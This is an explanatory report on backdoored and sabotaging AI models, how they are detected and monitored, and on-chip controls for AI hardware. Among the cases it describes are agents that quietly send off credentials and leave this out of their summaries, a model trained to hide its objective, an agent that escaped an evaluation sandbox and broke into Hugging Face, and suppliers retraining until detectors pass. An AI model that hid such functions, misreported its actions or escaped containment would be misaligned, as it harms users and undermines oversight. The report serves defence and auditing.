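A saboteur with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without using poisoned examples. In the Microsoft paper *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough. Such an edit leaves no training examples for a scanner to extract. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not yet seen this attack in real use.

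Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports that the edit leaves marks in the weights, which AI agents can help find. An agent built a detector that flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test without a clean version for comparison, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing against a clean version when one exists. This kind of edit changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many slightly.

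A 9.7% false-alarm rate would be a problem on a public website. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. If ten of the 9,000 had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about nine of them and about 870 clean models, so the site would need a second, much more selective check.

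*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, compared detection methods on different kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An auditor may therefore have to reject a supplier's model while unable to show the supplier, or a court, a prompt that makes it misbehave.

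### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop backdoor detectors. NIST ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen, some of which had planted backdoors. Repeated tests of this kind are better evidence than a study in which the same people plant the backdoors and look for them.

Khilar cites TrojAI's conclusion that examining weights is most effective when the model is small and the auditor can compare it with a collection of other models already known to be clean or poisoned. The results get much worse when the model is big and complicated.

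Khilar reports that another detector, designed for small sets of weights that users add to an existing model, perfectly separated clean from poisoned additions in models with 1.5 billion parameters. In models with 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and thresholds set for one size did not work for the other. One possible reason is that large models have spare capacity. Researchers whom Khilar cites suggest that such a model might store a backdoor with so little disturbance that weight analysis could not find it.

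### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic reported a game in which human teams had to find out what was wrong with a model. Researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, including by exploiting that system's supposed flaws. One of these was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective when asked.

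Four teams had three days to discover the model's objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. They interviewed the model, used sparse autoencoders and searched the data for suspicious passages. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both, the game doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more. A supplier might publish its weights but is much less likely to hand over its training data.

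The hidden objective also affected ordinary answers, such as recipes, so the teams could notice odd behaviour and then look for its cause. If a model had a backdoor and nobody typed its trigger, the teams would have no odd behaviour to investigate.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the checks that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag either of two benign ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. The result suggests that Anthropic would catch a model that sabotaged its work openly, which is easier than catching one that waits to act.

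### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good the auditor is. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved two results about such backdoors. Both depend on assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved, like those behind modern cryptography.

One result is that if unforgeable digital signatures exist, a saboteur can give a model a backdoor that no efficient test will find when the auditor can run the model but not see its weights. A test is efficient if the time it needs doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The assumption about signatures is fairly safe, since banks and software companies already rely on them.

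The other result covers an auditor who has all the weights, but only for certain simple networks with two layers. If two mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, no efficient test can distinguish the networks with a backdoor from the clean ones. The first problem, *continuous learning with errors*, is to find a hidden wave-like pattern in noisy data. The second, *sparse principal component analysis*, is to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

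Later researchers, cited by Khilar, have extended results of this kind to some image-recognition models and found a class of deeper networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. If their assumptions hold, the results show that no efficient scanner can work on every kind of model. They would also rule out a method that always recovers the trigger, because an auditor could detect the backdoor by trying the trigger. None of the results that Khilar cites covers a large language model, so they don't prove that one could contain an undetectable backdoor.

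### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and other colleagues published a partial answer in 2024. A user may be able to avoid a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, provided that the correct answers follow a known kind of rule. Suppose the correct answers are known to obey

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every number r. If a shop charges 3 euros per item, for example, the price of 7 items equals the price of 27 items minus the price of 20, or 81 − 60 = 21 euros. A user who wants f(7) can choose a random r, ask the model for f(7 + r) and f(r), and subtract. If 7 is the trigger, the model will almost never see it.

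The proofs cover several families of mathematical functions and allow for some errors in the model. They don't cover requests such as "write a letter to this customer", because nobody knows how to replace that request with random ones and combine the answers into a good letter.

For language models, researchers have to rely on experiments. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing an unknown backdoor using a dummy one, based on the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. This method could be useful without a mathematical guarantee, but as with safety training, a user who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that it worked.

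### When detection is possible

The impossibility results assume that the saboteur constructs the weights directly. A saboteur who can only add documents to someone else's training data has less control, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko argues, in Khilar's summary, that a trigger too hard to learn can't be planted this way, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct a learnable one. Khilar's 14 successes fit this argument, but they are a weak test of it because they involved only six different triggers, all short phrases.

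If Kaneko is right, an attack that needs only 250 planted documents is detectable in principle. That conclusion doesn't extend to attacks by a supplier that controls the whole training process, because the supplier can set the weights to anything it likes.

The Alignment Research Center, an American research organisation, studied a defender who has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. The saboteur's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender has unlimited computing power. As Khilar gives the result, the defender's best chance of being right is the larger of ½ and

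1 − Θ(V × ε)

where ε is the share of inputs on which the saboteur has changed the model's answer. V, known as the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns models of that type can fit. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If that factor were 1 and V were a million, a backdoor that affected one input in ten million would give the defender a 90% chance. A backdoor that affected one in a million would leave the defender tossing a coin.

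A rarer backdoor is easier to detect for a defender with unlimited computing power. Such a defender can use the model's other answers to work out what a given answer should have been, and a rare backdoor leaves almost all of those other answers intact. A real auditor can't do that calculation for a large model. The formula also shows that detection is harder in larger models, because they can generally fit more patterns.

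### A large model with no clean original

Suppose a company downloads the weights of a leading model from a supplier that won't answer questions. The supplier trained the model from scratch, and any backdoor may have been there since early in training. The table shows what each method needs besides the weights.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | Can the company get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A prompt containing the trigger | Only by luck |
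| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences | A clean original and labelled examples of the trigger | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Another model presumed clean, and prompts close to the trigger | Perhaps |
| Trigger traces in weights | A clean original and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | No |
| Microsoft's February scanner | The tokeniser, and poisoned examples that the model has memorised | Only if the saboteur used such examples |
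| Detector for edited neurons | Nothing | Yes, but it finds only this kind of edit |

The company could still try the last two methods and activation matching. But a leading model may be far larger than the models in most of these studies. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has about 1,100 times as many parameters as the models in which Khilar read triggers from the weights. TrojAI's experience suggests that the methods would perform worse on a larger model, but nobody knows how much worse.

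The supplier's skill matters at least as much as the model's size. Researchers usually plant a backdoor that works and then look for it, while a supplier could run every published detector before release and keep retraining until none detected the backdoor. By adding just one term to the training formula, Khilar defeated a method that had found every ordinary backdoor.

A clean scan is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the company starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a backdoor, and a scanner with no false alarms finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors, as Microsoft's apparently did in its tests, the suspicion should fall to about 1.3%. If it catches only 10% of the backdoors a careful supplier would plant, the suspicion should fall only to about 9%. The published experiments support the 88% rate for backdoors like the ones tested, but they provide no good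 estimate of the rate for a supplier that is trying to pass the scan.

The results carry over much better to a modified copy of a well-known public model. The auditor has the original, can fine-tune clean versions of it for comparison, and may face a saboteur with less skill and computing power than a leading AI company. Examining weights is already worth doing here, especially before giving the model access to passwords or important files.

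A cooperative supplier could give the auditor copies of the model saved earlier in training for comparison. But the auditor would have to trust the supplier's claim that the earliest copy was clean.

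## What does watching a model or agent at work reveal?

A company that can't tell whether a model is safe by examining its weights can still watch what the model does. An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to run a command, read a file or send a message. The computer it runs on can record every call and every network connection. If a backdoor makes the agent copy a password file to a foreign server, the record can show the copying even if nobody knows what triggers the backdoor.

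A monitor can detect a hidden function only when it activates. Someone who reads the agent's records in the morning may find that it deleted the backups overnight. Checking each call before it runs can stop the first harmful act, but it also delays harmless ones. Reading records afterwards works better when the harm takes many steps, as it did in Volt Typhoon's intrusions.

### An upload to Beijing

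In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere ran the model on tasks that Microsoft designed for AI security analysts. One task was to write a rule for detecting malware that arrives in a computer's temporary folder and then runs. Instead, the model listed the contents of that folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud. Its reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. The upload failed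 because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no route to the internet.

When Cohere repeated the task, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere estimated that such behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and calculated that a service handling ten million agent actions a week might have up to 100 cases. If the estimate rests on a single event, it is very rough, because one upload in 100,000 calls is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 18,000 to one in four million.

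Alibaba does not appear to have publicly explained the incident. It did not answer questions from VentureBeat and The Register, according to Cornelißen. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company was not immediately available for comment outside business hours. VentureBeat queried the storage address and found nothing there, but the address may have existed during the test.

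Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. It could plausibly be left over if Alibaba taught the model to use tools in practice environments on Alibaba's cloud, where saving a file may have been a routine step that the model occasionally repeats elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

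Cohere sells models to governments, so it would benefit if governments avoided free Chinese ones. AI developers pointed out this conflict of interest within hours, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026). *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes another co-founder, Nick Frosst, as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". One upload attempt by one model is weak evidence for a claim about Qwen models in general.

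Cohere published its raw records and a script for repeating part of the test. According to Bot Mutiny, one developer who had doubted the story went through them and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

### Replaying the command

To find out what led to the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own record, including an unfinished command, and let it continue, repeating this hundreds of times at each step. In 23% to 36% of these continuations, the model tried to reach an address where programs on a cloud server can fetch that server's credentials. At one step, the share of continuations containing a web address jumped from 4% to 92%.

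These percentages do not measure how often the model would start such a command by itself. Anyone asked to finish a half-written command for contacting a server will probably name one. Critics also noted that the model's continuations included addresses at Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody had run other companies' models in the same environment for comparison.

The Israeli security company Check Point then replayed the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Each replay began after the test string and before the destination, so the model only had to supply the address. It produced 52 different addresses, some of them invalid (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). In other replays, which Check Point started from an earlier point, swapping the order of two file-transfer programs in the model's check of its tools changed how often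 the model then wrote a command to contact a server.

A backdoor for stealing data needs somewhere to send it. The model produced 52 different addresses in 64 attempts, which is evidence against it having memorised one destination for this situation. But as Check Point acknowledges, all its replays began after the model had started a tool call, so they can't measure how often the model attempts an upload that nobody requested.

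Cohere's clean repeat is better evidence against an ordinary backdoor. The backdoors in the SilentCall study, described below, responded to their trigger at least 99.6% of the time. If something in Cohere's task had triggered such a backdoor, a repeat would have been clean at most 0.4% of the time. One clean repeat should therefore lower the odds of such a backdoor, compared with an accident, by a factor of about 250.

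A saboteur could instead make a model misbehave at random on very rare occasions, so a clean repeat would be only weak evidence against sabotage. Using one of those occasions to send a meaningless test string would be odd. But testing a connection can be the first step in a theft, so the harmless content doesn't rule out sabotage either.

Running the original task from the beginning many more times would help. If the true rate for that task is one in 100,000, an investigator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one more upload. The same number of runs with other models would show whether the behaviour is specific to Qwen.

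Cohere noticed the attempted upload because it logged the calls its sandbox blocked. On a developer's laptop with normal internet access, Cohere says, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed. Someone monitoring only the model's reasoning would have expected no tool calls. Cohere concluded that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary", and this holds whether or not the model was hiding anything.

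### Information sent to an expected address

A company can block an agent from contacting any address that its task doesn't require. That would have stopped the Qwen upload, but it is less useful when the program has a good reason to contact its maker.

In 2026 a vulnerability database run by the Chinese government carried a warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the warning, versions released between April and June could send users' location and identity information to remote servers without their consent (eWeek, *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide*). Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and described the code as a way to identify prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. No public independent audit has shown that the code allowed remote control or the theft of source code. It had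 been active for about three months before the fix (Techzine, *A world turned upside down*).

Claude Code normally exchanges data with Anthropic's servers. If a program adds a few extra details to messages like these, a monitor that records only where the messages go will miss the added details. An undocumented function that does this still counts as hidden functionality under MITRE's definition.

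### Weaker code for some customers

Some harmful behaviour involves no suspicious action. When a customer asks a model for a program, the model should write one, but one line of the code may contain a harmful security flaw.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer or setting, and ran each combination five times. Without a description, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

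That comparison is less striking than it looks because each description was used in only 250 programs. With that sample size, the highest of 121 results could be expected to reach about 25% by chance alone. Although a customer would at least notice a refusal, the refusals are stronger evidence that the customer's identity mattered. DeepSeek-R1 declined about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

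In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a study in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. This 19% is an increase, whereas CrowdStrike's 19% was the share of vulnerable programs before any increase.

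If 20% of programs would otherwise have been vulnerable, for example, a 19% increase would raise the share to about 24%. No customer could detect that from one program, or even from a hundred. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two customers, an investigator would need about 1,850 programs for each.

CrowdStrike suggested that this could be an unintended effect of training. Chinese rules require AI models to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to speak critically of certain groups may also affect how it works for them. Other researchers have found that narrow training can have wide effects. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

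DeepSeek's pattern also makes little sense as sabotage. A saboteur would gain more from flaws in American military software than from flaws in an app for Uyghurs, and would want flaws that are easy to exploit rather than somewhat more mistakes of various kinds. The Qwen3-Coder result is more worrying because a US defence contractor is an obvious target for sabotage. But a model that has read many hostile descriptions of such companies might treat them worse even if nobody planned it.

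Comparisons can help separate these explanations. A gap that also appeared for French or Indian defence contractors would suggest a general reaction to military work. If American models showed the same gap, a Chinese plan would be an unlikely explanation. Neither comparison could settle whether the gap was intended, since a developer that wanted deniable sabotage might choose training data that produced a small, general effect.

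A customer can reduce the risk without settling the question. Removing the organisation's name and nationality from requests withholds the information that the model reacts to, although file names and comments in the existing code may still reveal it. The customer can also have another company's model review the result.

### Checking every tool call

Monitoring works better when the harmful function needs an extra action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. When the system date reached 2026, the agents did what the user asked but also made a tool call that sent the user's credentials elsewhere.

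In the main tests, the agents' replies did not mention the extra call. When the researchers showed the call and its result to the same model without the backdoor, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. A user who stopped reviewing individual calls and relied on the agent's summary would therefore not learn of the theft. Eighteen standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either. The average scores of the 8-billion-parameter models with backdoors differed from the original's by less than one percentage point.

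The researchers then tested a monitor that examines each call before it runs. A small, fast classifier first checks whether the call looks dangerous on its own. If it does, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The table gives the results for 10,007 calls.

| Monitor | Planted calls caught | False-alarm rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
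| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

An agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 164 false alarms with the classifier alone and about 17 with the recommended combination, which uses Qwen3.5-2B. Seventeen a day is manageable, but a company with 100 such agents would get about 1,700, and staff who have to review that many may start approving calls without reading them.

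The delay should be shorter in normal use. In the test, 43% of calls went to the second model because many of the calls were malicious. If nearly all calls were legitimate, only about 16% would need the second check, and the average delay would fall to about 0.2 seconds.

Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect detection rate is a narrow result. Every malicious call in the test contained the same command, so the result shows that the monitor recognises this command in thousands of different conversations, but not how many other kinds of theft or sabotage it would catch. A backdoor that only made the agent's code slightly less secure would produce no extra call for the monitor to check.

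The model judging the agent might also have a backdoor. A company that distrusts a supplier's agent has little reason to trust a judge from the same supplier, even if that judge did well in a test where nobody had tampered with it.

Pallakonda and colleagues found the backdoor in two other ways. Both require the model's weights, whereas anyone who runs the agent can use the monitor. The first is to make the model choose its words more randomly than usual, which sometimes causes the hidden call without the trigger. The second is to train a clean model in the same way and compare the two sets of weights, which is more realistic for a website that distributes models than for an ordinary user.

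### Functions spread over several agents

A monitor that judges tool calls one at a time may miss a function whose parts look harmless separately. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested detection in groups of agents that share a task. Several tools returned encrypted fragments of a program along with their normal results. No agent received the whole program, and separate software assembled it after the agents had finished.

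The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five language models. The hidden program was complete and ran in 428 of them. Their detector read the record of all the agents as it grew and flagged 99.5% of these attacks, typically with 12 steps left. Since an average run had 14 steps, most alarms came early enough to stop the program from running, if the defender controlled what happened after the agents finished.

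The detector flagged about 1% of runs that contained no fragments. Its false-alarm rate was higher when fragments were present but the attack failed. An operator would probably want those alarms too, because a tool was still inserting hidden material.

Before the first fragment arrived, the detector flagged almost nothing, as expected. Afterwards it relied heavily on the length and apparent randomness of the encrypted text. When the researchers removed these clues, the detector flagged attacks later and transferred poorly between sets of tools. Training a language model on the raw text recovered part of the lost performance. General-purpose detectors that look for unsafe behaviour could not distinguish the attacks from safe runs.

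Reading the whole record also helped less than the researchers expected. When the encrypted text stood out, a detector that saw only the latest tool result caught as many attacks as one that read the whole record. The full record helped only after the researchers hid the obvious clues. So the 99.5% rate is mainly evidence that strange text is easy to notice. Fernandez Arias and colleagues warn that a backdoor in a model's weights may leave no such trace in the record.

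### Where a provider can observe a model

Companies that offer AI models over the internet are well placed to monitor them. Every request passes through their servers, so they can see the prompts, the answers, the tool calls the model requests and which account is paying. They can also look for the same pattern across millions of users, which no single customer can do.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models during *inference*, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, though that doesn't make the methods ready for a regulator to use. Ansari concludes that they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, because it could falsify the records or lie about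 which model it is using.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two. The conclusion about governments does not depend much on the exact ratings, because a provider that controls both the model and its records can always deceive someone who relies on those records.

A skilled user can also make monitoring harder for a provider by spreading work over many accounts, so that no single account looks suspicious. Closer monitoring would help, but reading every request intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording who has trained a large model.

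Downloaded models cannot be monitored from one place. If 10,000 people run the same open-weight model on their own computers, there may be 10,000 separate records or none at all. The developer does not receive the users' requests and may not know who they are. A fine-tuned copy may also have lost the developer's built-in restrictions. For these reasons, Ansari treats local use as a gap in the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies deploying models under their control, and that this assumption no longer holds when the weights of powerful models such as the Chinese Kimi K3 are released.

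| Where the model runs | Who can monitor it directly | What may go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Provider | Work split among many accounts; a dishonest provider |
| Company's own servers | The company | Calls and connections that it doesn't record |
| Private computer | The computer's owner | Almost everything, to outsiders |
| Hacked computer | The intruder, and the owner if they look | Activity that resembles the owner's own |

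The last row covers an agent that an intruder hides on somebody else's machine. If the agent sends its requests to a commercial model, the provider and the owner of the network could each notice it. If it carries its own model, no provider is involved, but the model takes up storage space. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters occupies about 4 gigabytes, and one with a trillion occupies about 500 gigabytes. The smaller model could fit unnoticed on many laptops, but the larger one would be hard to hide outside a data centre.

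Running a model also uses memory and processing power, which can slow a computer down. But an agent that waits for a signal doesn't have to load its model until the signal arrives. Before then, the computer's owner would have to find it as they would other dormant malware, by recognising its files or noticing how they got there.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody had planted a backdoor. According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the agent was taking part in an approved evaluation with its safeguards deliberately relaxed. The test was known about in advance and the agent was in a sandbox, but it escaped, found and combined real security flaws, and reached systems that Hugging Face was using to serve customers.

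Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the breach from 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent gained access, established a foothold and set up a channel for sending commands on the first day, but the number of actions didn't rise sharply until the third. A monitor that reacted only to unusual volume might therefore not have raised the alarm until two days after the agent got in.

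The records let investigators follow the agent from one system to the next. But being able to reconstruct its actions in detail afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have understood the records as they arrived. At ten seconds per action, one person would need about 49 hours to read them all, and most of the individual actions might look like ordinary administration.

Defenders can use AI to read records faster. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped contain the OpenAI agent. Defenders can run such a model on their own machines without sending sensitive logs to another company, but they should then restrict and monitor it too.

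## Are built-in controls on AI chips dormant capabilities themselves?

When someone runs an AI model on their own machines, outsiders may see nothing of what it does, so some researchers and lawmakers want to get information from the chips. An *on-chip control* is a function built into an AI chip that reports where the chip is or how it is used, or limits its use. To work against smugglers, the control must be one that the chip's owner can't switch off, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the hidden functions that inspectors look for.

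### Four controls

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades such controls from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A "near-term" control needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Control | What it does | Maturity in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | Shows that a chip is within some distance of a known server | Near-term |
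| Remote attestation | Sends a signed report of what the chip is running | Near-term using existing commercial technology; requires R&D if it must resist a hostile government |
| Expiring licence in hardware | Slows or stops the chip unless somebody renews the licence | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Lets an outside authority slow or stop the chip | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

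For a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time t limits the chip's distance d from the server:

d ≤ (speed of light × t) ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, since a congested network can delay the reply from a chip in the next building. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in the permitted area, but it can't prove that the owner has moved it elsewhere. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University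 research centre, recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* says smugglers can route the signals through other computers. But a detour only adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look close. A smuggler would do better to extract the key and put it in a machine near the server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead of by a key. This worked up to 100% of the time in small tests.

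Estimates of the cost of location verification vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system would cost under $1 million for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, still very little compared with the value of the chips.

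Remote attestation also relies on a secret key. Nvidia's H100 chip has keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) has a valid signature, and can produce a signed report for another machine to verify. Ansari notes that attestation did not yet work across many chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands. Even a perfect report would confirm only that the chip was running a particular model, and that model could have a backdoor.

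James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, has designed an expiring licence. Thousands of small security blocks on the chip would each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A signed licence would top up the allowance, and a block whose allowance reached zero would cut off an essential part of the circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add up to about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. In another design, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

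Remote disablement can use the same machinery. An authority that wants to stop a chip simply doesn't renew its licence.

### The buyer's view

The American government could use an expiring licence to stop a smuggled chip, but a foreign buyer who depends on the chip would then have a function already in its computers that another state could use to shut them down. That function fits the definition of a dormant capability, even if the manual describes it and the seller never intends to misuse it.

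Oslo's bus operator could protect a bus from remote commands by removing its SIM card, but isolating a chip with an expiring licence will also eventually stop it, because the chip can't run without new licences. To keep it running, the buyer needs a steady supply of them from the party it is worried about.

The buyer could test the documented off-switch by letting a licence lapse on one chip, but this wouldn't reveal a second, secret switch. If a signed command activated the secret switch, the buyer couldn't guess that command, just as a tester couldn't have guessed the key to the xz Utils backdoor. Photographing the circuit, as in the chip-imaging study, would take most buyers too long on a chip as large as the H100.

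A location check, by contrast, doesn't stop anything, though it could reveal roughly where a military computer is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the checks, says the software would report only an approximate region and could not see what the chip was working on. I find that persuasive for the software as proposed. But a location check in firmware has the same weakness as a bus's update channel, because whoever can sign a new version may be able to add other functions.

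### The H20 dispute

Nvidia made the H20 chip for Chinese data centres to comply with American export limits. At the end of July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues". The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*).

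In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips contain any of the three. It argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have serious security flaws. Nvidia does accept monitoring software that customers choose to use.

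The denial doesn't settle the matter, because a company with a secret off-switch would deny it too. The accusation is also weak, because the quoted statement relies on what American experts said, not on an examination of an H20. Those experts may have been describing what Nvidia could build. Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the key needed for location tracking. The key makes tracking easier to add, but it isn't evidence of a working tracker, let alone an off-switch.

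China had reason to worry about future chips. Earlier in 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had described plans for a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In August, a White House official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

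The chip trade kept changing, but the technical question remained unresolved. Within two weeks of the summons, the US government licensed sales of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Reason (2025). By February 2026, attention had moved to the more powerful H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the conditions on H200 licences were hard to audit once the chips were in China. It also noted that the Chinese government could approve imports selectively or require buyers to take Chinese chips as well.

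### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to catch smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. It was not yet law on 4 December. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The final text was expected within days.

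The March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether somebody had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count, so the department could satisfy the law without adding anything to the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits may give a smuggler time to move chips around, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

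The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

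In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. At the time, the company would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had developed and deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. A smuggler has no reason to turn on an optional monitoring tool, so the software's value against smuggling will depend on whether customers can refuse it.

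The act doesn't require a kill switch, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and the licence would be checked before a chip could connect, so a buyer who accepts a reporting function now can't be sure that the next generation of chips will only report.

### Could a buyer check the controls?

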